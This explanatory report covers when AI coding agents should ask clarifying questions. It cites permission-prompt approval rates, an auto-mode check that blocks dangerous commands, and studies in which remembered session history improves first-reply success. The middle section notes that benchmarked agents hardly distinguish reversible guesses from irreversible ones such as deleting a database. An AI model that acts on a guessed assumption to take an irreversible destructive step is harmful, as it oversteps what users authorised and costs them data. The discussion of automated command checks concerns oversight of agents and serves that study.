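Questions interrupt people, and people who get too many may stop reading them. The best evidence comes from permission prompts, which ask the user to approve a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic put a clearly dangerous command in one prompt, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

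Users can't answer a clarifying question like "Which branch do you mean?" with "yes", but they can accept a suggested option just as automatically. They reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents, so they seem to read plans much more carefully. This is a reason to collect assumptions and open questions in one plan instead of raising them one at a time.

Many agents also run unattended. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their finished work in the morning, so an agent that stopped to ask a question at midnight would sit idle until morning. In auto mode, a check approves or blocks Claude Code's commands without involving the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, far more than the testers did. But a check for dangerous commands won't necessarily reveal which of two similar branches the user wanted to delete.

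For such cases, OpenAI advises letting the model state its assumption and continue if the assumption is reasonable and reversible. This works for the colour of a button, which the user can change later, but not for deleting a database. The agents in UnderSpecBench hardly distinguished between the two kinds of situation.

Interruptions can also be useful. In a research programme run by Anthropic, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that friction between people and Claude was common but often productive, because it pushed people to work out what they wanted.

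### Remembering earlier answers

People find it especially annoying to answer the same question twice. A tool could avoid this by learning from past sessions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, give the example of a user who asks a tool to "normalize" some data. That could mean either of these:

```python
def normalize(x):
    return (x - x.min()) / (x.max() - x.min())

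def normalize(x):
    return (x - x.mean()) / x.std()
```

The upper version turns the values 0, 5 and 10 into 0, 0.5 and 1, and the lower version turns them into about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the user has always meant the lower version, a tool with access to earlier sessions doesn't need to ask.

Xu and colleagues built 600 coding sessions from HumanEval tasks, with simulated users who keep leaving out the same kinds of information. A model sees five finished sessions with a user and then gets a new, ambiguous request from the same user. Averaged over 12 models, this history raised the share of tasks solved in the first reply by 15.6 percentage points, with the largest gain for Claude Opus 4.8 (from 24.3% to 60.3%). It also shortened the conversation by an average of 0.81 turns. The share of tasks solved by the end rose by only 6.8 points, so the history mainly helped models solve tasks sooner.

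To test whether the models had learned about the user, Xu and colleagues also gave three of the models sessions from other users. The table shows the share of tasks solved in the first reply.

| Earlier sessions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| From other users | 29.0% | 15.7% | 34.7% |
| From the same user | 31.0% | 17.7% | 46.7% |
| From the same user, checked for evidence | 44.3% | 18.3% | 51.3% |

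GPT-5.5 gained nearly as much from the raw history of other users' sessions as from the user's own. Only GLM-5.2 clearly did better with the user's own history. The comparison may understate the value of personal history, because each simulated user has two of only six habits, so other users' sessions often show the same ones.

For the last row, another model first checked whether the history contained consistent evidence about the missing information. If it did, the model pointed to the most useful session, and if not, it listed what was unclear so that the coding model could ask. Two general-purpose memory systems did worse than this check with all three coding models, and with DeepSeek and GLM they also did worse than supplying the full history.

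The simulated users never change their habits, so the benchmark can't penalise a model for relying on an outdated answer. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* suggests that real users do change their minds. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) uses 140 scenarios to test whether a model can decide when to keep remembered information as a lasting preference, use it only once, check it against an outside source or ask the user. For example, if someone wanted a quick script without tests last week, the model shouldn't conclude that they never want tests.

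Users can also write down their answers to recurring questions. Codex reads a file called AGENTS.md at the start of a session, and OpenAI recommends it for guidance that people would otherwise repeat. If the file includes a line such as "normalize means subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation", Codex doesn't need to ask what "normalize" means in later sessions, and the user can see and change the line.
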